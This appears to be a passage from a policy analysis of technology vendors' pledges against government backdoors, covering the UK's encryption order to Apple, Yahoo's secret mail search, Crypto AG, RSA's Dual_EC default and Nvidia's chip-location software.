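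On 1 October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, covering only British customers. The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters report, gives the same scope but dates the order to July. Two senior British figures told the *Financial Times* that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw the order.

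A vendor's home government can therefore constrain a foreign government, which cannot remove that constraint by changing its own law. But in this case the US government protected its own citizens and then lost interest. American pressure apparently greatly reduced the number of people the order covered, but did nothing for people in Britain.

The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of what it later called a change of circumstances, presumably the replacement of the first notice. Apple would not discuss the end of the case, but told Computer Weekly that it still could not offer ADP in Britain and was "gravely disappointed" (*Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*). Apple filed a second complaint in July 2026.

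### The judgment of 19 November 2026

The government still maintained that confirming or denying that Apple had received a notice would damage national security. Its witness said ministers and officials had consistently done neither. Three judges rejected this position in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* [2026] UKIPTrib 9 and stated that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice.

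The tribunal found that the government had already departed from its own policy. According to Stanciuc's *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (2026), *The Times* and the *Financial Times* had cited official sources, and the tribunal inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the briefings. The Home Office replied that leak inquiries had found no source, but gave no details about them. The government had also let Apple brief senior members of the US administration. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the Home Office produced no assessment of whether the April 2025 disclosures caused harm.

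The judges concluded that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice. They also examined official evidence more strictly than in the past. In 2025, after MI5 gave false evidence in another case, a court had held that judges should defer to the government's view of a security risk only if they trust how officials prepared it. Keenan and Basri believe this is the first time a British court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

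The contents of the notice are still secret. The judges accepted that publishing all the material would damage national security, and will decide later which parts they can release. They also issued two judgments that the public cannot read, a private one withheld from the campaign groups and a closed one withheld even from Apple.

The tribunal also did not decide whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple has five grounds of challenge, and according to Stanciuc two of them need no secret hearing. One is whether the power extends to interception outside the United Kingdom, and the other is whether the government can use a notice to dictate how secure a company makes its services. If Apple wins on the latter, the government would probably have to let it offer ADP in Britain again, unless Parliament then changed the law. According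 to KBY Technologies, Apple also questions whether the government consulted it properly and whether the notice interferes disproportionately with human rights.

### The government's case for access

After the tribunal confirmed the notice, the government defended it in a statement printed in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The government argued that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals should not be beyond the reach of the law. It saw no reason to treat online data differently from a criminal's home, car or parcels, which a judge can authorise it to search. It also said that it never has direct access to a company's systems, and that the notice "simply requires" Apple to remain able to help as it has for years.

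Much of this is persuasive. ADP is optional, so Apple holds the keys to the backups of customers worldwide who never turn it on. If Apple considers that safe enough for them, it cannot easily argue that it is reckless for British customers. ADP also prevents Apple from supplying evidence it used to provide, such as the Pensacola gunman's iCloud backups. The Record points out that Apple's servers cannot detect child abuse images in files they cannot read. Any check would have to run on the user's device before encryption, and Apple abandoned its plan for such a check in 2022.

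The police could instead hack a suspect's phone, as the FBI did in San Bernardino. But in 2018 two technical specialists at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that relying on hacking conflicts with demands that governments disclose every security flaw they find. They also doubted that criminals would switch services after learning that the authorities had access to one. If they were right, a notice would still help to catch people after it became public, which would strengthen the case for issuing notices but weaken the case for keeping them secret.

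The comparison with a house search is imperfect, however, because a warrant affects the people who live in the house, while a notice determines how well a company can protect everyone the notice covers, including people nobody suspects. A hacker or a foreign intelligence service might steal the keys that Apple holds for the police. Most customers accept that risk or have never thought about it. ADP was for the minority who did not want to accept it, and the British government took that choice away from them.

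The government also says that such decisions belong with elected ministers and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Parliament passed the Act, and Apple's engineers have no mandate to decide what evidence British courts can obtain. But Parliament could not examine this use of the power. When a member raised the matter in 2026, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, declined to answer. The argument is also weaker for the first notice, because it affected people in other countries, who had not voted for the ministers or the Act.

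### Whether Apple kept its word

The relevant pledge here is Apple's statement that it has "never built a backdoor or master key" and never will. Apple's 2021 promise to refuse demands to widen its photo check did not cover encryption.

No public information contradicts this. But Apple does not need a backdoor to read a standard iCloud backup, because it holds the keys. The pledge rules out a hidden way in, but not access through keys that the vendor openly keeps. Apple's denials about its Chinese data centres had the same gap. After February 2025, the pledge's value to a customer depended on where they lived and what they had done before then.

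| Customer | ADP since February 2025 | Can Apple read the backup? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside Britain | Still on offer where Apple offered it before | Only if ADP is off |
| In Britain, ADP already on | Apparently still working | No |
| In Britain, ADP never switched on | No longer on offer | Yes |

Apple seems to have kept its promise to customers abroad in substance as well as in wording, while a notice reportedly covered their data too. For British customers without ADP, it kept only the wording. Britain has 39 to 40 million iCloud users, according to the consumer group Which?, cited in Liberty (2026). Most of them would probably never have used ADP, so far fewer lost something they wanted, though nobody has published a figure. If one in a hundred would have switched it on, that is about 400,000 people.

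Observers disagree about whether the withdrawal was a refusal. Computer Weekly writes that Apple withdrew ADP rather than comply, while Martin thinks Apple effectively complied by withdrawing it. Each may be right about a different notice. The first covered the whole world, so a change confined to Britain could not have satisfied it, and Apple apparently refused most of it. The second covers only British customers and, by the government's account, requires Apple only to remain able to help. Apple may already have been doing most of that when the second notice arrived. It would still have had a reason to file its second complaint, because the notice may be what stops Apple from bringing ADP back.

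Withdrawal did Apple little harm. The engineering cost (K in the earlier inequality) was close to zero, and the change was certain to become public because Apple announced it. The loss from exposure (L) was probably small too, since customers could see that Apple had not deceived them and many would blame the government. Apple also kept its British sales and avoided building a tool that other states could demand. For the same reasons, the withdrawal is weak evidence of what Apple would do if refusal were more damaging. The precedent also gives other governments that only want to keep strong encryption from their own residents reason to think that Apple will remove it.

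Customers could back up to a computer at home instead, and because Apple withdrew ADP openly, they at least knew they might need to. If Apple had secretly changed ADP, they would have relied on protection they no longer had. But customers took no part in the decisions. British ministers chose what to demand, with a Judicial Commissioner's approval if they followed the Act. Apple chose to withdraw the feature in one country, and American officials helped determine whose data the next notice would exclude.

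### What outsiders could check

The law prohibited Apple from speaking, whereas the government was silent under its own policy to "neither confirm nor deny", which it could have dropped at any time. The rationale for the policy is that if officials denied false reports and stayed silent about true ones, their silence would confirm the true ones. But the government applied the policy selectively. According to a letter from two members of Congress that the tribunal quotes, Britain allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General and the vice-president but explicitly barred it from discussing details with Congress.

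The usual ways of questioning a government did not help outsiders learn about the orders. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, upheld the Home Office's refusal to say whether it held any information about a notice to Apple (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). When Apple filed its second complaint, even Privacy International, which was already suing over the same power, did not know what the complaint said.

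The public had only leaks and a missing feature to go on. The withdrawal of ADP in Britain was strong evidence that something had happened there, but it did not show what the government had demanded or whether Apple had complied. Customers can infer even less from a feature that is still available, because a government may already have ordered the vendor to weaken it. For several weeks in early 2025, people in Britain could still switch on ADP although Apple had reportedly already received the notice. Customers elsewhere never saw any change, even though the notice reportedly covered them too.

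Secrecy also reduced the benefit of refusing. A gag order can hide a breach, but it also prevents a vendor that has resisted from proving it. Apple seems to have held out against a worldwide demand from a friendly democracy, which would be the best evidence yet that its promises are credible. But for 22 months it could not lawfully tell its customers that the demand existed.

The public learned as much as it did because the circumstances were unusual. Apple is one of the best-known companies in the world, the protection was a visible setting, and the order angered an American administration whose officials were willing to talk about it. If a smaller vendor received an order about a feature it had not yet released, the public might never find out. The lack of reports about other companies is therefore poor evidence that they have received no orders or have refused the ones they received.

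## Security vendors that complied in secret

The public is more likely to hear about a refusal than about secret compliance. A vendor that has fought a government usually wants its customers to know and will tell them once the law allows, but when a vendor has complied in secret, both it and the government have strong reasons to stay quiet. The public record therefore probably makes vendors look more resistant than they are.

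Suppose governments make 20 secret demands, and vendors refuse ten and obey ten. If six of the refusals become public but only one case of compliance does, vendors will appear to have refused six times out of seven, when they actually refused half the time. Gag orders reduce this bias somewhat, because they hide refusals too. Yahoo fought a surveillance demand before a secret American court in 2007, and its customers didn't know at the time.

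Yahoo, the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG and the American security company RSA all did secret work for intelligence agencies that later became public, although RSA denies that it knowingly weakened anything.

### Yahoo's search of incoming mail

In spring 2015 Yahoo searched all its customers' incoming email, across hundreds of millions of accounts, for a set of characters supplied by American intelligence officials. Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (2016) revealed the search about a year and a half later, citing two former employees and a third person who knew of the events. Some surveillance experts said it was the first known case of an American internet company searching all arriving messages for a spy agency.

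The order to Yahoo came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on national security surveillance. According to The New York Times' *Yahoo Said to Have Aided U.S. Email Surveillance by Adapting Spam Filter* (2016), investigators knew that agents of a foreign terrorist organisation were using Yahoo's mail service, but not which accounts. The agents' messages carried a distinctive digital "signature", so Yahoo stored copies of any messages containing it and made them available to the FBI. The aim was far narrower than hunting for political dissidents, and a judge had approved the signature, but Yahoo had to examine everyone's mail to find the matching messages.

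According to Reuters' sources, Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and her colleagues complied partly because they expected to lose in court. Yahoo had lost its 2007 case and given in after the government threatened it with a huge fine. Some employees thought the company could have won this time.

The *Times*, citing a government official and other people familiar with the matter, reported that Yahoo had adapted an existing system for finding spam and child abuse images. If the report is correct, this is the closest known instance of the expansion that Apple promised in 2021 to refuse, although the scanning took place on Yahoo's servers and not on customers' devices. The article's first version described modified filters for spam, malware and abuse images. About four hours later, in the passage on Yahoo's method, the *Times* wrote only that the company had "piggybacked" on an existing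 scanning system that also looked for malware, though the article still opened with the filter for spam and abuse images.

Former employees rejected this account. Three of them told Reuters that the search ran in a module attached to the core of the mail servers' operating system, far below the software that sorts mail (Reuters' *U.S. Pressed to Disclose Secret Court’s Order on Yahoo Email Search* (2016)). The filters for abuse images examine only pictures and video, so they could not have searched text. Nobody had told Yahoo's security team about the order, and when the team found the program in May 2015, it thought hackers had installed it. In The Intercept's *Ex-Yahoo Employee* (2016), a former employee says that a change to the mail filters would not have alarmed the team. Two sources gave Motherboard a similar account.

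The former employees' version is more convincing because it explains why the security team suspected a break-in. Government officials also had a reason to make the search sound routine. But the news outlets may have been quoting some of the same few people, and several Yahoo employees were angry with the company. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the order, so Yahoo is only a possible example of a vendor widening a child-safety filter for a government.

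Such a filter would be easy to widen. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped Microsoft develop its system for detecting abuse images, told the *Times* that no engineering limitation prevents companies from using these filters to search for other things. An existing filter may also strengthen the legal case for widening it, as with BT's Cleanfeed. Reuters' *Yahoo Email Scanning For U.S. Spy Agency Shows Push to Recast Privacy* (2016) reported that a senior intelligence lawyer had compared such searches to virus scanning and argued that they needed no warrant.

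If the former employees are right, the lack of a suitable tool did little to protect Yahoo's customers, because the company's own engineers wrote one. Yahoo's head of security, Alex Stamos, resigned after learning that Mayer had authorised the program, and told his staff that a flaw in its code could have let hackers read the stored emails.

Yahoo first said only that it was a law-abiding company. The next day it called the Reuters report misleading and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems", but it did not deny that the scanning had existed in 2015. According to Fortune (2016), the program ran only briefly before the security team discovered it and Yahoo took it down.

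Two weeks later, Yahoo (2016) wrote to the director of national intelligence, asking him to confirm whether there had been an order and, if so, to declassify it. The company complained that American law severely punishes companies that speak about such orders. General counsel Ron Bell, who signed the letter, was one of the two executives who had reportedly kept the security team uninformed.

Officials briefed a few congressional staff but told Reuters they were unlikely to release the secret court order to Yahoo soon (Reuters' *Why a Secret Court Order to Yahoo Will Likely Remain Hidden* (2016)). A law passed in June 2015 requires the government to publish the court's significant rulings, but according to EFF, the Justice Department argued that the law did not cover earlier rulings. A federal judge later ruled for the department in EFF's suit for the court's records, *Electronic Frontier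 Foundation v. United States Department of Justice*.

### The agencies that owned Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold governments cipher machines to encrypt their diplomatic and military messages. From 1970 it belonged to the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. Miller (2020) told the story in *The intelligence coup of the century*, a *Washington Post* investigation based on the two agencies' leaked internal histories.

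In 1951, the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed over dinner with his friend, the American codebreaker William Friedman, to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. (The University of Warwick dates the agreement to 1953.) The CIA later paid Hagelin to keep to it. In 1967, the company released an electronic machine whose inner workings were designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Three years later, the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75m through a Liechtenstein law firm that concealed their names. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

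This kind of cipher machine scrambles a message by combining it with a long stream of characters that should be impossible to predict. The NSA's design produced a stream that looked random but repeated itself often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. This sometimes cut the time to break a message from months to seconds. Crypto AG sold secure machines to friendly governments and weakened ones to everyone else. The agencies later required that any weakness escape detection by the usual statistical tests and look like a mistake if anyone found it.

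The machines did not secretly transmit their keys, and the NSA still had to intercept each message to read it. As with Apple's iCloud keys, a denial of a "backdoor" could have been literally true.

More than 120 countries used the company's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s, and the leaked files name at least 62 of them. At times in the 1980s, its machines accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The BND withdrew in 1993, and the CIA carried on until it sold the company's assets in 2018. Reporters published proof of the ownership in 2020, 50 years after the purchase.

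Experts had suspected the company for much of that time. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, wrote that the backdoors were old news and only the documents were new. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. Argentina became suspicious after the Falklands War of 1982, and Crypto AG sent its scientific adviser, who was secretly working with the agencies, to Buenos Aires. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler and said the main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. The case suggests that suspicion of a breach can harm a vendor much less than proof.

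The Swiss authorities had opportunities to find proof. According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees the country's intelligence services, Crypto AG's former head of research went to the federal police in 1977. He told them who owned the company and that it deliberately weakened machines for export. An army signals office did not obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country until 1982. It found that the circuits did not match the user documentation, but could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

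The police tried again in 1994, after Iran had jailed one of the company's salesmen for nine months as a suspected spy. They questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company, but could not establish who owned it. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993, but told the police that it had no evidence of foreign agencies behind the company. It also used its knowledge of the weak machines to read other countries' messages.

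Crypto AG no longer existed by 2020, so it could not respond to the charge. One successor firm, CyOne, refused to discuss its history. The chairman of the other, Crypto International, said he had known nothing and felt betrayed.

The earlier inequality applies only when the vendor and the government have separate interests, so it does not cover this case. After 1970 the company had no reason to refuse its owners, and its customers could not have learned this from any promise it made.

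### RSA's default random number generator

RSA sold BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies used to add encryption to their products. In December 2013 Reuters, citing two sources, reported that RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made Dual_EC the toolkit's default random number generator. The sum was reportedly more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. In the inequality, such a payment is part of F, the cost of refusing, because a vendor that refuses the deal forgoes the money.

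Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys without breaking the cipher. The Dual_EC generator calculates its numbers using two published constants, which came from the NSA. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number linking them. Anyone with that number and a short stretch of the generator's output could predict everything that followed. They did not show that the NSA had kept such a number, and nobody has publicly proved it since.

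A weakness in a default setting affects every customer who keeps that setting, and most do. The vendor can also truthfully say that it forced nobody to use the default. RSA defended itself this way, noting that BSAFE offered other random number generators.

RSA had made Dual_EC the default in 2004 and kept it for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. In September 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden revived the suspicion, and the US standards agency NIST advised against using the generator. RSA then told its customers to stop using it.

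After the Reuters report, RSA "categorically" denied making a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew to be flawed. It said it had trusted the NSA in 2004 and had later relied on NIST's judgement. It did not deny that it had a contract with the NSA or that the agency had paid it. The denial is plausible for 2004, three years before the public warning. RSA's inaction after 2007 is harder to accept, although complacency could explain it as well as complicity could. If RSA is telling the truth, a pledge to refuse would not have protected its customers, because the company did not know it was being asked to weaken its product.

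Outsiders can take over a hidden weakness. In December 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that intruders had altered its firewall software, which also used Dual_EC. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced one of Dual_EC's constants with their own.

### What exposed the three vendors

| Vendor | Secret work began | Became public | Source of the exposure | What a buyer could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
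| Yahoo | 2015 | 2016 | Former employees | Nothing, since the search ran on Yahoo's servers |
| Crypto AG | 1951 | Partly from the 1970s, proof in 2020 | Released archives, then leaked histories | The cipher, with expert help, but not the owners |
| RSA | 2004 | Possible weakness in 2007, contract in 2013 | Researchers, then leaks | The published generator and the default, but not the contract |

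Ordinary customers exposed none of these cases, though some buyers were better placed to detect weaknesses. The Swiss government could examine the Crypto AG machines it bought and influence their design, and the parliamentary committee believes the government never received a weak one. Crypto AG engineer Juerg Spoerndli and a colleague became convinced they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of scrambled text with the original. Most foreign buyers had neither the engineers' skills nor their access to the design.

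Publication worked best for Dual_EC. Anyone could study the generator, so two outsiders found the possible weakness within three years of RSA adopting it, without a leak. But they could not make RSA act on it. A public log of firmware would similarly help outsiders notice a changed update, but it would not reveal a weakness they did not recognise or a program running on the vendor's servers.

### Transparency reports and warrant canaries

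Yahoo published regular transparency reports about government requests. Mayer opened one by writing that the company fought hard to preserve its users' trust. *Yahoo scanned users' email for U.S. intelligence agencies* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2016) pointed out that the company had left the mail search out of its report.

A fuller count of government requests would have revealed little. American law lets companies report secret national security orders only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499. An order to search everyone's mail adds at most one to that total, as does an order about a single suspect. The count would also have left out Crypto AG's ownership and RSA's contract, because neither was a legal request for customers' data.

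A warrant canary is a public statement that a company has not received a certain kind of secret order. The company removes the statement if such an order arrives, so that customers can infer it. Reddit left its canary out of the transparency report it published in 2016, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way. Readers could guess that an order had arrived, but not what it required or whether Reddit had complied.

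A warrant canary usually gives only one warning and is of little use to a large company that receives secret orders all the time. A more specific statement, such as that a company has never searched all its customers' mail for a government, would be more informative. But a government might treat removing the statement as an illegal disclosure, and Britain's ban on revealing a technical capability notice may be broad enough to cover this.

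### How common secret compliance might be

The three exposed cases cannot show how often vendors comply, because nobody outside government knows how many secret demands vendors have received or how many they have refused. There are only hints, such as a fact sheet that the Swiss parliamentary committee received in 2007. It described many makers of cipher equipment as deliberately building weaknesses into products for certain customers, at the instigation of the United States and some of its allies. The fact sheet came from the defence ministry, whose intelligence service was exploiting such weaknesses and was well placed to know. But the committee's report does not name the makers or give their number.

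Experts told Reuters in 2016 that the NSA or FBI had probably approached other mail providers, since investigators did not know which accounts their targets used. Google said it had never received such a request and would answer "no way", according to Tom's Guide's *Yahoo Spied On User Emails for US Government*. Twitter also denied receiving one and said it would go to court if it did. Microsoft said it had never secretly scanned email as Yahoo reportedly had, but did not say whether anyone had asked it to.

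The known cases may also be unusual. Yahoo's executives angered their security staff by hiding the search from them, and the CIA and the BND wrote detailed histories of their operation that somebody could leak. A vendor that told its security team about its cooperation and kept few records would be much harder to expose.

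## Nvidia's promise of no backdoors and no kill switches

Nvidia has changed its position mostly in public, unlike the vendors that secretly helped intelligence agencies, which left outsiders little to examine until someone disclosed the help. In August 2025 it rejected controls built into its chips and defended optional software that customers control. In November 2026 it announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use a tool that shows where those chips are. Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully" with US policy. There is still no public evidence of a kill switch.

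### The summons over the H20

By mid-2025 Washington and Beijing wanted opposite things from Nvidia. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was promoting a bill to require location checks on AI chips. It would give the Commerce Department six months to write the rules, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The idea was plausible, since Reuters' sources said Google already tracked its own AI chips. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring such checks.

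Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates a 21 July post in which China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might plant backdoors in chips and use them to control devices remotely. On 31 July the CAC, the internet regulator that had ordered Apple to remove WhatsApp, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, the AI chip it was selling in China. The regulator named no specific flaw but cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

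China summoned Nvidia about two weeks after the Trump administration let the company resume H20 sales there, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia had little to fear from a fine, which Geopolitechs put at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) at most for a company. A formal cybersecurity review was the greater danger, because failing it could have stopped government agencies and state-owned companies from buying the chip.

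Nvidia replied the same day, saying its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". It published its pledge five days later.

### The wording of the pledge

Nvidia wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", addressing both governments in one sentence. The words "do not" gave the Chinese regulator the statement of fact it had asked for, while "should not" was a policy argument that Nvidia needed to persuade people in Washington to accept.

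Nvidia supported the argument with the history of the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption that the government could still read. The chip relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. Nvidia noted that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence. It concluded that any built-in override creates a single point of failure that attackers can exploit.

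The comparison is a strong argument against a kill switch, because Nvidia's processors run medical scanners and city traffic systems as well as data centres, and anyone who stole the means of disabling them could do enormous damage. It is a weaker argument against a location check, because an attacker who broke into a system that only receives location reports would learn where the chips are but could not read their data or disable them.

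Nvidia also distinguished fixed hardware from optional software. It called a kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and likened it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It said it had always supported monitoring software that runs "with the user's knowledge and consent".

This defence depends heavily on the customer's freedom to decline the software. A vendor can take that freedom away by changing its terms of business, without issuing an update.

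The post also commits Nvidia to less than it first appears to. Apple wrote in 2021 that it would refuse government demands to widen its photo check, but Nvidia did not say that it would refuse anything, or what it would do if Congress required a kill switch. Nvidia mentions the future only in the closing line, where it wrote that this is not how trustworthy systems are built, "and never will be". That sentence is literally about trustworthy systems in general, though most readers would take it as a commitment about Nvidia's own chips, as Nvidia presumably wanted.

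Nvidia objected to secret backdoors and to controls that could disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent". Much of that criticism would not apply to a control that Nvidia announced openly and wrote into a contract. Nvidia also did not discuss location checks, which had prompted the Chinese summons, except to deny that features for finding a lost phone were a model for a kill switch.

### Software that can show a chip's location

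Four months later, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, and had been demonstrating it privately. Nvidia confirmed this, according to the Reuters report, which The Star carried as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The Chinese regulator had therefore been at least partly right about tracking, but no public evidence shows it was right about remote shutdown.

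In its announcement, Nvidia described the product as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for keeping data centres running. It listed five uses, from saving energy to finding failing parts, and none concerned smuggling. It mentioned location only when describing a dashboard that would group servers by the site where the customer had enrolled them.

Nvidia also repeated its denials and added one about tracking, writing that its chips do not have "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The word "hardware" mattered because Nvidia had just built a way to track chips with software. It told Reuters that its servers could only read data from registered systems and could not control them.

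Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* described the product as a software version of the hardware tracking that American lawmakers wanted and Nvidia had opposed. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, noted that because the software is optional, it might be of limited use against smugglers, who have no reason to install it.

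### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia made the product generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* guide, it consists of an agent, a small program on the customer's servers, and a service that Nvidia hosts. The data centre operator installs the agent on each server and enrols it with the service.

The agent collects telemetry, meaning routine measurements of the machine, including each chip's power use, temperature, workload and errors, as well as the server's network traffic (Nvidia, 2026). In its launch post, Nvidia said the agent collects only machine data and cannot change the server's settings. It also released the agent's source code so that customers could check this. The data can show how hard a chip is working, but not which model a client is training on it.

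According to Nvidia's *Architecture* guide, sending the data to Nvidia is optional, and the agent can store its readings locally instead. A customer that needs a report from Nvidia's service has to send the readings to Nvidia.

The service also checks each chip through attestation, in which a device uses a signed statement to prove its identity and which firmware it is running. The agent requests measurements of the chip's firmware, and the chip signs them using certificates that trace back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer requests it.

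Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H20, the chip that started the dispute with Beijing, belongs to the older Hopper generation, so Fleet Intelligence can monitor it but cannot attest to it.

Nvidia's launch post does not explain how the service estimates a chip's location, but an Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025 that it would use the time delay in communications with Nvidia's servers. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip between server and chip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100 × t km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km of it, so it cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away.

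Someone cheating can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem closer, as long as the replies come from that chip. A signature made inside the chip can help show that they do. Without one, another machine near the server could reply in the chip's place.

Signals take indirect routes through networks and are delayed along the way, so location estimates are less precise than physics allows. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not neighbouring data centres from each other. These methods also cannot show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company renting computing power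 in Malaysia would look like any other customer there.

Finally, the customer can download an inventory report that Nvidia's service has signed. Nvidia recommends these reports for regulatory compliance and audits. The signature lets an auditor confirm that the service generated the report and that nobody has altered it since.

The signature does not prove the list is complete. Suppose a cloud company buys 1,000 chips for a data centre in Malaysia and secretly sends 100 of them to China. It installs the agent only on the servers that stay, and the report correctly lists 900 chips in Malaysia. An auditor would catch the company by comparing the report with its purchase records and asking to see the other 100. Fleet Intelligence makes it harder for a dishonest customer to falsify records, but it cannot find a smuggled chip that never contacts Nvidia.

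The operator can also remove the agent. On some common versions of Linux, an administrator can do this with a single command, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide. The agent only observes the chip, so the chip should keep working without it. This makes the agent very different from a kill switch. Any penalty for removing it would have to come from Nvidia's terms or from a regulator.

### What Nvidia reportedly told Foster

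In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the location-check legislation and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing" but had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays the interview and notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

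Foster is the only source for these conversations, and as a supporter of the legislation he benefits if people think it is practical. The two statements can also both be true, because the association speaks for many chipmakers, some of which may find tracking harder than Nvidia does, and it called the mandates only "potentially" infeasible.

Other evidence supports Foster on the main point. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the legislation, says that Nvidia had already described software location checks as "technically feasible to develop", and that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips. By the time Foster's interview appeared, Nvidia had also released a tool that it had said could indicate which country a chip was in. Even if a strict mandate would be difficult to meet, Nvidia could track chips roughly and had left the decision to its customers.

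Foster admitted that he had not asked why Nvidia did not adopt tracking voluntarily. The company's public explanation, at least until the autumn, was that smuggling was not a serious problem. When MIT Technology Review asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling, Nvidia did not answer directly, but said that the number of diverted chips was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had.

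### From optional to compulsory

Nvidia first made partner status depend on the tool in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites an early November 2026 Bloomberg report that cloud companies there had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. A company could presumably still decline to register and go without partner status.

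On 30 November Nvidia announced in a press release that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the US that rent out AI chips over the internet. Nvidia now described the product as an anti-smuggling tool that customers could use to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

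The requirement does not cover American cloud companies or, as worded, foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. Nvidia did not explain whether "non-US" refers to a company's nationality or to the location of its data centres. Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia also gave no start date or list of chip models, and did not say what would happen to a company that refused or whether BIS would receive data outside audits. Voltgrid News calls the tool a condition of buying chips. Nvidia has not said so, but that is the natural reading, since its main way to pressure these companies is to stop supplying them.

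Some customers may welcome the requirement. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), he worried that compliance work was slowing sales to honest buyers in Malaysia, but said his company would gladly promise to use the tool if that helped it win approval for chips under the Commerce Department's new remote access rules.

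Nvidia acted under heavy political pressure. Reports that its most advanced chips had reached China had angered both parties in Congress, and Huang, who had returned as chief executive a week earlier, was about to face three days of hearings. Bloomberg saw the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). No statute required Nvidia to impose location checks, though Congress was still considering legislation on them.

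The hearing on 3 December showed how little political support Nvidia had. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of endangering national security for profit.

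In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the committee that the US government sets policy and that Nvidia must comply fully, whatever that policy is. He said that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", a purpose the company did not mention when it announced the tool a year earlier. He also committed Nvidia to sharing information with the government but did not say whether this included the tool's data.

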